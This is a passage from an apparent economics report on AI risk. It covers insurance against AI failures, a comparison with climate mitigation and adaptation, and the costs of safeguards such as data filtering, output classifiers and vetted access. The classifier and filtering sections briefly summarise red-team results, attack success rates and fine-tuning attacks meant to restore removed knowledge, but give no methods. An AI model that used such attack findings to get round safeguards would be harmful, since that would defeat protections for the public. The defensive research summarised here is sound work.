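Self-insurance is worth 7.4 to her without an insurer but only 0.5 with one, so it is a substitute for market insurance. Protection leaves her 5.6 worse off without an insurer but 0.4 better off with one, so it is a complement. Ehrlich and Yin say that whether protection is a complement depends largely on whether insurers monitor it and reward it with lower premiums. They think this is unlikely in ordinary health insurance, where everyone pays a premium based on the average risk.

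The effect of insurance also depends on how likely the loss is. To cut a 10% chance of loss to 4%, the same person would pay up to 7.8 without insurance. With full insurance and an insurer who can see the protection, she would pay only up to 5.4, the fall in her premium. If the insurer can't see it, she would pay nothing. Insurance can therefore reduce the demand for protection against unlikely losses even when monitoring is perfect. Fair insurance with perfect monitoring makes her judge each measure by its average effect, as the basic model assumes.

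In the last column, the buyer still self-insures without any monitoring. *Behavioral foundations of the substitutability between insurance and self-insurance* (Pannequin, Corcos and Montmarquette, 2016) points out that an insurer doesn't need to observe self-insurance. But this assumes the policy pays a fixed sum chosen by the buyer. Once a backup has reduced her loss to 79, she needs only 79 of cover, which costs 39.5. If the policy instead reimbursed whatever she lost, for a flat premium of 45, she would have no reason to pay for the backup. A hospital with that kind of policy will keep good backups only if the insurer checks them or leaves the hospital to bear part of the loss.

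### A laboratory test

Pannequin and colleagues tested whether 117 people in Montreal treated insurance and self-insurance as substitutes. In each of six rounds, a subject started with 1,000 units of experimental money and had a 10% chance of losing all of it. Subjects could buy insurance, self-insurance, both or neither. The price of insurance varied between rounds, as did a fixed fee of either 0 or 50, but the price of self-insurance stayed the same. The first 5 units spent on self-insurance secured 90 units of wealth, and further spending had diminishing returns, up to a maximum of 730 units secured in total.

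| Price per unit of insurance cover | Average insurance cover | Average wealth secured by self-insurance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (half the fair price) | 389 | 219 | 609 |
| 0.10 (the fair price) | 323 | 277 | 600 |
| 0.15 | 287 | 296 | 584 |

As the theory predicts, subjects bought less insurance and more self-insurance when the price of insurance rose, but they responded less than they should have. At a price of 0.05, a unit spent on premiums bought 20 units of cover, while even the first units spent on self-insurance secured only 18 each. Subjects should therefore have bought no self-insurance, but on average they secured 219 units with it. They seem to have aimed for a total of about 600 units and divided it between insurance and self-insurance.

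Pannequin and colleagues conclude that subsidised insurance could crowd out self-insurance without leaving people better covered overall. They also think the results help explain why insurers require burglar alarms and security doors instead of relying on prices to encourage them. The effect was fairly weak, though, with a correlation of only 0.12 between the price of insurance and the amount of self-insurance, and the subjects played for small sums. The experiment also didn't include self-protection, so it doesn't show whether insurance encourages people to prevent losses.

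### What AI insurance covers in 2026

Businesses that use AI need cover for damage to their own data, systems or operations, and for liability when an AI system harms a customer or someone else who then sues. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that most cover for AI agents is "silent", meaning it comes from cyber, professional and general liability policies that insurers wrote without pricing AI separately.

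A buyer with a silent policy gets no reward for using AI carefully. A hospital that lets an agent change one system at a time pays the same for its AI risk as one that lets the agent change everything. This is the case in the last column of the earlier table, except that the insurer may not have charged for the expected loss.

Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies, and some sell policies that cover it explicitly, though the terms are still inconsistent. An exclusion leaves the buyer to bear the whole loss, so the buyer also gets the full benefit of any precaution against it. But a small firm may not survive the loss, and its victims may then get nothing. Ordinary policies also typically exclude the catastrophic risks that worry governments most.

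AI cover has no going rate because insurers have mostly not charged for it separately. Cristian Trout and colleagues think that by 2030 large businesses could buy cover worth billions of dollars, if insurers cooperate on standards and data. Trout, the report's lead author, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and many of his coauthors work for insurers, so they have an interest in the market growing.

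An insurer needs to know what precautions a buyer takes before it can base the premium on them. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers ask about safeguards and staff training, and require performance tests and red teaming, in which experts try to make the system fail. Insurers could use the scores to set premiums, much as they use security tests in cyber insurance. They could also read independent audits and arrange for model suppliers to monitor how customers use the models.

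This information goes out of date quickly. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete doubles about every four months. If an insurer tests an agent at the start of a one-year policy and the customer keeps upgrading to the newest model, the agent may handle tasks eight times as long by the end of the year. Past claims are an even poorer guide, because they describe older systems. In a survey Trout and colleagues cite, nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In another, only one business in five said it had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys differed in whom they asked and what they asked, but they suggest that insurers know less about their customers than they think.

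A second difficulty is that a fault in one model could cause losses for thousands of policyholders at once, because three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects $10 million in claims a year and will rarely face more than $20 million. If all the firms use one model and lose the money only when it fails, expected claims are still $10 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $1 billion.

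An insurer must hold enough capital to pay claims, and investors might want a return of 5% a year on that capital. For an expected loss of $10,000 per firm, the insurer would then have to charge each firm about $10,500 if losses are independent and it holds enough for $20 million of claims. If the losses all come from one model, it would have to charge about $57,000, which many firms would refuse to pay.

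Trout and colleagues therefore advise insurers to exclude losses caused by failures at the model's supplier, at least for now. Businesses would then bear the losses from the failures they can do least to prevent. They can still limit the damage by keeping backups or arranging to switch to a second model, and without insurance they have a stronger reason to do so. But only the supplier can make the shared failure less likely, and an exclusion in its customers' policies does nothing to encourage the supplier to do so.

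### Can insurers make developers safer?

Insurers sometimes act like private regulators. They inspect buildings, refuse careless customers and pay for safety research. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when these efforts reduce harm by more than moral hazard increases it. He argues that they can do so only if the policyholder would have taken too little care even without insurance.

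For example, the developer of the hospital-records agent had only $15 million to lose, so it skipped $1 million of tests that would have halved a 10% chance of $40 million in harm. Suppose the law requires it to buy insurance for the full $40 million, and the insurer can see whether it runs the tests. The fair premium is $4 million without the tests and $2 million with them, so the developer spends the $1 million on testing.

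The developer wouldn't buy this policy voluntarily. Without insurance it expects to pay only $1.5 million for the harm, while the tests and the lower premium would together cost it $3 million. The insurer also can't rely on a deductible, the part of each loss that the policyholder pays, to get the developer to run the tests. The tests would be worth buying only if the deductible were at least $20 million, and the developer doesn't have that much. The developer must therefore be required to buy insurance, and the insurer must check that it runs the tests.

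Trout expects insurance to improve care most when a catastrophe would harm people who aren't customers. Companies already have a reason to prevent small product failures, because customers may leave after one. He says AI developers also take too little care to prevent catastrophes because they are racing for market share, they benefit from one another's safety research without paying for it, and their founders tend to be overconfident. They might also expect a government to rescue them. Whether insurers correct any of this depends on the type of risk, policyholder and insurer, and on how the insurance market works.

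He doesn't expect a suitable market to develop by itself. He recommends compulsory insurance with high limits for catastrophic risks only. Ideally, a single specialised mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, would cover the few leading developers. Developers couldn't use a pure captive, an insurer owned by the company it covers, because the company would mostly be insuring itself. He also finds that insurance works best with strict liability, or with liability that falls on only one party, because the insurer then has less need to guess whom a court would blame.

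The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff are more sceptical, drawing on lessons from cybersecurity in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025). According to Trout's summary of the sceptics' evidence, insurers have underpriced policies to win customers, failed to coordinate with each other, and encouraged policyholders to tick boxes or hide information. In the records example, a test report that looks thorough but finds nothing would earn the same $2 million discount as real testing, unless the insurer could tell the difference.

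This evidence is strongest against relying on an ordinary competitive market, which Trout doesn't propose. A single insurer has no rival to undercut, and it can fund safety research without helping a competitor. But it also has less reason to price accurately, and a mutual's owners might prefer low premiums to strict inspections. The disagreement is over whether a carefully designed mandate would fix the failures seen in cyber insurance, and no such mandate exists for AI that could provide evidence either way.

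### A simulated insurance market

In *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026) simulated 300 firms over 300 days, with and without insurance for AI failures. Qwen3-8B, a small language model, decided for each firm whether to use AI, which of four suppliers to choose, and whether to buy insurance. An AI agent carried out office tasks such as tidying files and updating records, and a program converted its mistakes into the losses used in the simulation. Yuan and colleagues ran the comparison three times, using the same starting conditions with and without insurance.

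With insurance, total bankruptcies among 900 simulated firms over the three runs fell from 13 to 4, or from an average of 4.33 per run to 1.33. The share of firms using AI at the end rose from 74.97% to 84.38%, and the firms' total capital was about 2% higher.

However, the simulation can't show whether insurance makes firms more or less careful. Yuan and colleagues held moral hazard constant and used the same rules to turn mistakes into losses in both versions. Firms could choose a safer supplier, but they couldn't spend money on safeguards that changed their risk, so insurers couldn't reward or discourage that spending. Testing the effect on care would require letting firms buy safeguards and varying what insurers could observe.

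The results suggest that insurance can increase total harm by encouraging firms to use more AI. On average over the 300 days, adoption was 26 to 30 percentage points higher with insurance. Without insurance, firms bore $4.64 million of losses large enough to support a claim. With it, they bore $3.08 million and insurers paid another $4.70 million. If these figures can be added, losses rose by about two-thirds, to $7.78 million. The increase may still be worthwhile if the extra AI use is productive enough, but fewer bankruptcies don't necessarily mean less harm. Yuan and colleagues count only losses to the firms, so harm to outsiders would weaken the case for more adoption.

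### Catastrophes too large for one insurer

After the attacks of September 2001, insurers withdrew terrorism cover, which delayed construction and grounded aircraft. Trout and colleagues warn that the same could happen after an AI disaster. In their worst case, about $100 billion of direct damage leads to several trillion dollars of lost output, partly because insurers suddenly stop offering cover.

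One proposal is to insure AI harms in layers. Ordinary insurers would pay for the smaller losses. For larger losses, a mutual insurer could pool the risks of the leading developers, and investors could buy catastrophe bonds, which pay interest but lose their value if a specified disaster happens. A government would pay for losses beyond that.

American nuclear power has had a similar arrangement for decades. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as later amended, a large reactor's operator must buy about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the large reactors must contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, so each owner has a financial stake in the others' safety. These contributions bring the total coverage to about $16 billion.

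Suppose five AI developers can each pay up to $10 billion, and each has a 0.1% chance a year of causing $100 billion of damage. A precaution that costs a developer $20 million a year would halve that chance, which is worth $50 million a year to society. These figures are invented. The table shows how much of that benefit developers would receive.

| Who pays after a catastrophe | Yearly saving to the developer that takes the precaution | Yearly saving to all five |
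|---|---|---|
| The developer at fault pays $10bn | $5m | $5m |
| The five share that $10bn equally | $1m | $5m |
| Each of the five pays $10bn | $5m | $25m |
| The developer at fault pays $5bn and the state pays the rest, free of charge | $2.5m | $2.5m |
| Each of the five pays $10bn and the state pays $50bn, for a fair premium | $30m | $50m |

Pooling weakens prevention if it only spreads money that the developer at fault would have paid anyway, as in the second row. If it brings in more money, as in the third, each developer has at least as strong a reason to take the precaution as before. Each developer that took the precaution would save the five a combined $25 million, more than the $20 million cost, so they would have a reason to make it a condition of membership. They would also need to inspect each other. Nuclear operators created an institute to do this after the Three Mile Island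 accident of 1979.

The nuclear precedent is encouraging but hard to apply to AI. A federal agency licenses and inspects American reactors, so their safety record doesn't show how much insurance contributed. A reactor stays in one place and has a known operator, whereas anyone can copy an open-weight model, and a criminal may use it to do damage years after its release. An AI pool would also have far fewer members. Five developers would each have to pay $3.2 billion to raise $16 billion, probably just as they were all losing customers and investors.

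The effect of state backing on prevention depends on when the state starts paying and what it charges. If it pays only for damage beyond what developers could pay, it compensates victims without weakening prevention. If it starts paying earlier, as in the fourth row, it protects money that developers would otherwise have lost, weakening their incentive to prevent harm. A fair premium removes this problem, and in the last row it makes the precaution worthwhile even for a developer acting alone. But to set a fair premium, the state would have to estimate a very small probability and check whether the developer had taken the precaution. If it charged everyone the same premium, the saving would fall back to $5 million.

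State backing can also lead potential victims to do less to protect themselves. Pannequin and colleagues cite evidence from Florida that federal disaster aid reduced demand for private insurance. Hospitals that expect the government to pay for an AI disaster may likewise spend less on backups. A government could limit this by paying in full only if a hospital had kept adequate backups.

Even a well-priced insurance scheme would not lower a developer's premium for reducing the risk of human extinction. Premiums depend on the claims an insurer expects to pay, and there would be no claims after extinction. The incentive to reduce that risk would therefore have to come from a tax, a safety rule or a direct restriction.

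## What climate models found about cutting emissions and adapting

Climate economists have studied a similar choice since the 1990s, with better data than anyone has for AI. Governments can cut greenhouse-gas emissions (mitigation) or help people adapt to a warmer climate with sea walls, new crops and air conditioning. Emission cuts correspond roughly to restriction, and adaptation to defence. In the main models the two are substitutes, but the best plan uses both. The sizes and timing of these effects are a much poorer guide to AI than this general result.

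### Emission cuts as self-protection

Kane and Shogren (2000), in *Linking Adaptation and Mitigation in Climate Change Policy*, treat climate change as a risk that people can alter. Cutting emissions is self-protection, which makes damaging climate changes less likely, and adapting is self-insurance, which reduces the damage if they happen. The best plan sometimes uses only one of them. For example, if other countries refuse to cut emissions, one country's cuts may achieve so little that it should only adapt.

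Bosello, Carraro and De Cian explain in *An Analysis of Adaptation as a Response to Climate Change* that a greater danger affects each measure in two ways. It changes the return on adaptation, for example, both directly and by changing the best level of emission cuts. The worked example from the basic model illustrates both effects, with restriction and defence each starting at 3.64. If the potential harm doubles while restriction stays fixed, the best level of defence rises to 5.56. But restriction is now worth more too, and increasing it offsets part of the rise in defence. Once society has adjusted both, each settles at 4.85.

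Both measures increased in that example even though they are substitutes. In *Can adaptation and mitigation be complements?*, Ingham, Ma and Ulph (2013) warn against treating such an increase as evidence that the measures are complements. As in the debate over AI, people who call the two measures complements often mean only that society should use both. Ingham and colleagues asked whether cheaper emission cuts would lead society to do more of both. In a range of models, they found that the two are generally substitutes.

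They found an exception when the cost of adaptation depends on the amount of mitigation. In an invented example, a two-metre rise in sea level will destroy a town worth $10 million, and a wall high enough to protect it costs $12 million. Cutting emissions would limit the rise to one metre, which would still destroy the town without a wall, but the wall would then cost only $4 million. If the cuts cost $8 million, the cheapest choice is to do nothing and lose the town. If they cost $5 million, the cheapest choice is to cut emissions and build the wall, so cheaper emission cuts lead to more adaptation. In AI, the equivalent is a restriction that makes defence cheaper.

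Adapting can also make any emissions target more expensive to meet. Air conditioning and desalination, for example, use energy and so can raise emissions. Likewise, if defenders protect themselves with a freely available tool for finding software flaws, it becomes harder to keep that tool from attackers.

*Adaptation Can Help Mitigation* (Bosello, Carraro and De Cian, 2012) assumes that countries have agreed to stabilise greenhouse gases at a set concentration. Adaptation lowers the cost of meeting this target, so the paper also calls mitigation and adaptation "complements rather than substitutes". But because the target is fixed, the model can't be used to test whether cheaper adaptation should loosen it. The emission cuts also partly crowd out adaptation, as they would if the two were substitutes. The 2013 journal version changed the phrase to "strategic complements rather than mutually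 exclusive", which is easier to defend.

### Adaptation chosen decade by decade

DICE, developed by the economist William Nordhaus, is a model of the world economy in which warming reduces output. De Bruin, Dellink and Tol (2009), in *AD-DICE*, added adaptation to it as a separate choice. Gross damage, G, is the share of output that warming would destroy if nobody adapted. Each decade, society chooses the fraction of this damage to avoid, P, to minimise

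G·(1 − P) + 0.115·P^3.6

The first term is the damage that remains, and the second is the cost of adaptation. Avoiding 15% of the damage costs about 0.01% of output, but avoiding 45% costs about 0.65%, so full adaptation is never worthwhile. At the best level of adaptation, G equals 0.414·P^2.6.

Under the best plan, adaptation avoids between 9% and 45% of gross damage, with an average of 33%. This average partly reflects the choice of parameters. De Bruin and colleagues chose them to reproduce DICE's total damage and to keep P between 30% and 80% when carbon dioxide doubles, a range they took from earlier studies.

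Their formulas show how much adaptation reduces the benefit of emission cuts. With T degrees of warming, gross damage is 0.0012·T + 0.0023·T^2.32. The table compares two levels of warming and includes adaptation costs but not the cost of cutting emissions.

| Warming | Cost without adaptation, share of output | Cost with the best adaptation, share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0°C | 3.30% | 2.40% |
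| 2.3°C | 1.86% | 1.46% |
| Saving from less warming | 1.44% | 0.94% |

Adaptation lowers the value of limiting warming by about a third. If adaptation avoids a share P of gross damage, society bears only 1 − P of each extra dollar of that damage, so the value of an emission cut falls by roughly P.

Adaptation does more than emission cuts to reduce the costs of climate change until about 2100, and its net benefits remain larger until 2140. Emission cuts bring few of their benefits in the first 60 years because the carbon cycle and the climate respond slowly. The best plan still includes early emission cuts. If society could use only one measure, it would do better with adaptation.

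The model's main simplification is that adaptation provides all its benefits in the decade when people buy it. This assumption fits running an air conditioner, but not building a sea wall that protects a town for fifty years.

### Adaptation that takes time to build

*Climate Policy and the Optimal Balance between Mitigation, Adaptation and Unavoided Damage* (Bosello, Carraro and De Cian, 2010) uses a model called AD-WITCH, which divides the world into twelve regions and includes both anticipatory and reactive adaptation. Anticipatory adaptation, such as coastal protection, is a stock that takes about five years to become effective and then lasts. Reactive adaptation, such as treating diseases that warming spreads, is an expense in each period. Research makes reactive adaptation more effective.

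With moderate damage and a discount rate of 3%, the best plan avoids 44% of the damage over the century. Adaptation accounts for 78% of that reduction and emission cuts for 22%. This split depends heavily on the discount rate, which is how much less a benefit counts for each year it is delayed.

| Assumed damage | Initial discount rate | Avoided by emission cuts | Avoided by adaptation | Total avoided |
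|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 3% | 10% | 34% | 44% |
| Moderate | 0.1% | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| High | 3% | 9% | 53% | 62% |
| High | 0.1% | 43% | 30% | 73% |

A dollar of benefit in 60 years is worth 17 cents today at a constant discount rate of 3%, and 94 cents at 0.1%. The lower rate favours emission cuts because their benefits come late.

In the moderate case, emission cuts alone avoid $3.05 trillion of damage in the year 2100, and adaptation alone avoids $7.92 trillion. Together they avoid $8.23 trillion, so the interaction is −$2.74 trillion. Adding emission cuts to adaptation avoids only another $0.31 trillion that year, about a tenth of what emission cuts achieve alone. These figures overstate how strongly a fixed amount of one measure reduces the value of the other, because society also chooses less of each when it can use both. With adaptation available, emissions are 10% higher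 in 2055 and 30% higher in 2100 than under emission cuts alone. Emission cuts, in turn, reduce spending on adaptation by 24% in 2050 and 12% in 2100.

Bosello and colleagues nevertheless call cutting emissions and adapting "strategic complements", meaning that the best plan includes both. Watkiss, Benzie and Klein (2015), in *The complementarity and comparability of climate change adaptation and mitigation*, found that definitions still differed across the literature.

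The best plan cuts emissions by 15% to 19% throughout the century, starting immediately. Adaptation spending is only $2 billion in 2035 but reaches $326 billion in 2060 and nearly $3 trillion in 2100. Over the century, society spends $73 trillion on adaptation and $4 trillion on emission cuts, before discounting. Adaptation alone raises world output by more than emission cuts alone do (1.26% against 0.98%), but it raises consumption by less (0.49% against 1.18%) because much of the extra output pays for the adaptation.

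### Who pays and who benefits

A country keeps most of the benefit of a sea wall it builds but shares the benefit of its emission cuts with the rest of the world. Suppose a country bears 5% of the world's climate damage and can spend $1 billion either on emission cuts that avoid $10 billion of damage worldwide or on a sea wall that avoids $2 billion of damage at home. The cuts would avoid five times as much damage, but only $0.5 billion of it at home, so the country builds the wall.

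AD-WITCH produces the same result on a larger scale. When each region considers only its own welfare, emissions are almost as high as with no climate policy. Adaptation spending reaches $3.2 trillion in 2100, compared with $2.8 trillion when regions cooperate. Developing countries account for about three-quarters of discounted adaptation spending over the century.

Some adaptation also benefits people other than the buyer. *Efficient adaptation to climate change* (Mendelsohn, 2000) distinguishes private adaptation, which people undertake for their own benefit, from joint adaptation, which has many beneficiaries. A household will buy an air conditioner without government involvement, but it probably won't build a wall to protect the whole town.

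The same bias probably exists in AI. A hospital receives most of the benefit of its backups, whereas a developer that withholds a model loses the sales and protects mainly other people. Heavy spending on defence is therefore weak evidence that defence is better value than restriction. The incentive to restrict may be even weaker than the incentive to cut emissions, because an access limit achieves little once any other developer releases an equally capable model. A country that avoids emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide still leaves a tonne less in the atmosphere, provided other countries don't emit more in response. But private buyers will also neglect much of cybersecurity, because it is joint defence, such as repairing software that thousands of companies share.

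Paying for somebody else's defence can also fail to increase it. In *International Cooperation on Climate Change Adaptation from an Economic Perspective*, de Bruin, Dellink and Tol find that foreign aid for adaptation fully replaces countries' own spending when they already adapt as well as they can. Similarly, a grant for backups would replace a hospital's own spending if it had already planned to buy them, but could do more good at a hospital that couldn't afford any.

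### How far the comparison with AI holds

The largest practical difference between climate and AI is that emissions can be measured in tonnes, and a tonne has much the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted. AI capability has no such unit, and a test score can't be converted into a number of attacks. Climate damage is hard to estimate even with good data on emissions and temperature. For the region that includes Russia, earlier studies predicted both gains from warming and spending on adaptation, so Bosello and colleagues imposed a damage figure that would justify the spending. For South Asia, they assumed in 2010 that adaptation would avoid 8% of the damage when carbon dioxide doubles, but in 2012 they assumed 23%. The 78% share is therefore uncertain even for climate, which is a reason not to apply it to AI defence.

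The climate results on timing mostly don't apply either. Emission cuts have to start early because, as the IPCC (2007) noted, their benefits would hardly be noticeable until around the middle of the century. Adaptation can wait because damage rises slowly and people can usually adapt within a few years. With AI, prevention often takes effect faster than defence. A developer can close an account in minutes, while a hospital may need months to install a filter, and attacks could begin on the day of release. A government that followed the climate schedule and left defence for later might have none ready when its restrictions failed. The discount rate also matters much less over such short periods. At 3% a year, a dollar of benefit in six months is worth more than 98 cents today.

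Emission cuts also prevent damage permanently, whereas most access limits only give defenders more time. AD-DICE can't represent the value of that time. In the model, each decade's adaptation has no effect on the next, so slower warming never gives people longer to prepare. Its finding that prevention and adaptation are substitutes is therefore not evidence against the complementarity between delaying an AI model and repairing software.

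Climate change also has no adversary. A sea wall doesn't change how fast the sea rises, but attackers respond to defence, which can make restriction and defence complements. The climate results are therefore a better guide to accidents, such as an AI agent deleting a hospital's records, than to deliberate attacks.

Bosello and colleagues' argument about catastrophes applies more directly to AI. Their model assumes that damage rises smoothly, so even high damage would justify limiting warming only to about 2.5°C. They still favour much deeper emission cuts, because adaptation doesn't stop the warming that could set off an irreversible disaster. They suggest that governments first choose emission cuts on precautionary grounds, without considering adaptation, and then adapt to the damage that remains. Choosing AI restrictions without considering defence is reasonable only if defence can reduce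 almost none of the harm. In the earlier example with $30 million of irreducible harm, cheaper defence still lowered the best level of restriction, though only by 8%.

The IPCC's *Adaptation and Mitigation Costs and the Linkages between Them*, which draws on Kane and Shogren, warns that governments may pay more than they need to for emission cuts if they ignore how people will adapt on their own. The opposite mistake is to count this adaptation twice. AD-DICE models adaptation explicitly, but this hardly changed the best emission cuts because DICE's damage estimates already assumed that people would adapt well. An estimate of the harm from an AI model may similarly assume that hospitals keep good backups. An analyst who then subtracts the benefit of those backups again will recommend too little restriction. If the hospitals don't have the backups, the original estimate was already too low.

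## Estimating the marginal cost of restriction

In the basic model, restriction has a single price per unit. In practice, restriction consists of separate measures, whose costs range from about 1% of a developer's computing bill to the loss of benefits across a whole economy. A marginal cost curve ranks these measures by the cost of each further unit of expected harm avoided. Researchers know fairly well what the cheapest measures cost but have hardly measured the cost of the most expensive. Even for the cheapest, they use proxies such as test scores to estimate the harm avoided.

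### Building the curve

Climate economists use marginal abatement cost curves to compare ways of cutting emissions. *Marginal abatement cost curves and the optimal timing of mitigation measures* (Vogt-Schilb and Hallegatte, 2013) describes the usual method. For each measure, an analyst estimates the cost per tonne and the number of tonnes it could save, then ranks the measures from cheapest to most expensive. For AI, the analyst has to use dollars of expected harm instead of tonnes.

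Suppose, using invented figures, that a new AI model would cause $100 million of expected harm a year. Novices who learn something dangerous from it would cause $60 million, and skilled criminals who use it for hacking would cause $40 million. Filtering the model's training data would prevent half of the harm from novices, and an output classifier, which checks conversations and blocks dangerous answers, would prevent two-thirds of that harm. Vetting customers before they can use the hacking capabilities would prevent 80% of the harm from criminals. A delayed release would halve both kinds of harm.

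| Measure, in the order society should consider it | Cost | Harm avoided alone | Cost per dollar avoided alone | Harm avoided when added in this order | Cost per dollar avoided in this order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filter | $1m | $30m | $0.03 | $30m | $0.03 |
| Vetting | $4m | $32m | $0.13 | $32m | $0.13 |
| Classifier | $3m | $40m | $0.08 | $20m | $0.15 |
| Delay | $20m | $50m | $0.40 | $9m | $2.22 |

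When each measure is assessed alone, the harm avoided adds up to $152 million, which is more than the model would cause. To avoid this double counting, the analyst picks the cheapest measure, works out how much harm remains, and recalculates how much of it each other measure would avoid. Once the filter is in place, the classifier avoids only $20 million of harm, so vetting becomes better value. When only the delay is left, it would cost $20 million and avoid $9 million of harm, so society should not add it, even though it looked like excellent value when assessed alone.

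Kesicki and Ekins (2012), in *Marginal abatement cost curves*, warn that curves which assess each measure individually can double-count, ignore interactions and leave out non-financial costs. *Technology interactions reshape the economics of China's coal power decarbonization* (2026) models Chinese coal power and finds that a 50% overlap between similar energy-saving measures reduces what they can achieve by up to about a quarter and shifts the best plan towards a more varied mix.

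Always picking the cheapest next measure can miss complements. Vogt-Schilb and Hallegatte give the example of electric cars and green electricity, which together save more than the sum of what each saves alone. Similarly, at some prices the delayed release and the hospitals' new filter were worth buying only as a pair. An analyst should therefore also test likely complements together, as if each pair were a single measure.

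Better defence raises the cost per dollar of harm avoided for every restriction, because there is less harm left to avoid. But it need not change which restrictions are worth having, and cheaper defence mainly displaces those with the highest cost per dollar avoided. If defence halved all the harm in the example, vetting would cost $0.25 per dollar avoided and the classifier $0.30, so society should keep both. The delay is more sensitive to better defence. If the model would cause $300 million of harm, adding the delay to the other three measures would avoid $27 million, more than its cost. If defence then halved the harm, the delay would avoid only $13.5 million, less than its cost, and society should drop it.

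The cost of restriction should include every loss to society: the computing and staff time used, legitimate requests that a safeguard refuses, slower research and benefits that users go without. A developer's lost revenue counts only in part, because some of it goes to rivals.

### Filtering training data

A developer can remove text on a dangerous subject before training, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on weapons-related biology by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They searched every document for listed terms, flagged those containing at least two, and used a small classifier to choose which of those to remove. Building and running this filter took 0.83% of the computing used for training. A version that relied on the list alone for most of the text took 0.61%.

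The filter's share of the computing would probably be lower for a larger model. About 70% of the filter's computing went into building it, which a developer does once, and the computing needed to run it depends on the amount of text rather than the size of the model. If a developer used ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text, training would take 100 times the computing, but the filter would take less than four times as much, so its share would fall to about 0.03%. This assumes the same filter would still be good enough. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats it as unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering.

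O'Brien and colleagues also compared stricter and looser filters. Random guessing would score about 25% on their tests of dangerous knowledge.

| Filter | Score on dangerous knowledge | Score on general knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 56.1% |
| Term list, then classifier | 30.5% | 57.4% |
| Term list only | 29.9% | 55.5% |

The two-stage filter lowered dangerous knowledge by 9.2 points with no apparent loss of general ability. Switching to the stricter filter lowered dangerous knowledge by only another 0.6 points and general ability by 1.8 points. Across these two steps, the marginal cost of filtering, measured in lost general ability, rises steeply. The exact slope is doubtful because part of the difference in general scores may be chance.

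The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore the missing knowledge, more than ten times as many as earlier safeguards. They could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, and one combined attack defeated every safeguard tested. O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions and did not test anyone's ability to make a weapon, so the amount of harm avoided has to be assumed.

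Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens (words or parts of words) from training data instead of whole documents. Their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous capabilities, so the study removed medical knowledge as a stand-in. The resulting model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to cutting computation by a factor of only about 30. Filtering became more effective as models grew, and scores in other subjects did not noticeably decline.

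Medicine also shows why compute is a poor measure of the full cost of filtering. The token-filtered models were about ten times less likely to answer common health questions correctly, and a public model with the same gap would be much less useful to patients. Filtering out knowledge of how to make a particular pathogen more contagious would disadvantage far fewer people, so the cost to society depends mostly on how precisely a developer can separate dangerous knowledge from useful knowledge.

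Outsiders can't easily check what filtering costs commercial developers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* points out that the documents published with models often omit how much data the developer filtered and how much computing the filtering took.

### Output classifiers

Anthropic has published computing and refusal figures for two generations of output classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the original version added 23.7% to the computing needed to run a model. It also increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the newer version adds about 1% to computing and refuses 0.05% of harmless queries. Anthropic measured this refusal rate over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 use, but estimated the added computing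 from Claude Opus 4.0 traffic.

Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on computing to answer 10 billion harmless queries, and each wrongly refused query loses $1 of value. The original classifiers would cost $275 million a year: $237 million in computing and $38 million in refusals. The newer ones would cost $15 million: $10 million in computing and $5 million in refusals.

Anthropic first built a classifier that examined each answer together with the request. It more than halved successful attacks by human testers but increased computation by 50%. Most of the later saving came from running a light check on every conversation and sending only suspicious ones for closer examination. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the final system adds a fortieth as much computation as the first. A restriction can therefore become much less expensive without becoming weaker, and a year-old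 estimate of its cost can be badly wrong.

In Anthropic's tests, the original classifiers reduced the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%. Testers then made 198,000 attempts against the newer system over more than 1,700 hours. They found one serious vulnerability and no method that worked across many kinds of dangerous request. These results are impressive, but they come from the company selling the model, and a success rate in tests isn't a measure of harm. An analyst who doesn't know the harm can still calculate how much of it the classifiers would have to prevent to repay their cost (see "Estimating the marginal cost of defence"). For the company in the example, they would have to prevent $15 million of harm a year.

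An average refusal rate can also hide a heavy burden on a few users. If advanced biology made up 0.5% of harmless queries and received all the wrongful refusals, the classifiers would refuse 10% of biologists' legitimate questions. That could lead a laboratory to switch models, though nearly all other users would notice nothing.

### Vetted access and delayed release

Developers can reduce the burden on biologists by vetting users and applying fewer safeguards to those they trust. For filtered models, O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping the sensitive knowledge in a separate database and connecting it only for trusted users. The filter then places little burden on those users beyond the effort of qualifying.

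The trouble of applying for access could be most of the cost of restriction. Suppose each check takes $100 of the developer's time and $200 of the applicant's. A thousand security companies would each gain $10,000 from access, so they all apply, and the checks cost $300,000. Ten thousand volunteers who maintain free software would each gain $150, less than the $200 applying would cost them, so none of them applies and society loses another $1.5 million. The total cost is $1.8 million, but the developer's accounts would show only $100,000 of it.

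No developer seems to have published an estimate of these losses. The evidence so far covers what each level of access permits. In the test of Claude Opus 5.5, the lowest level of special access removed hardly any of the blocks, and the next level removed them all. A scheme that vets people but grants them only the lowest level can therefore incur nearly all the cost of checking them while giving them almost none of the benefit.

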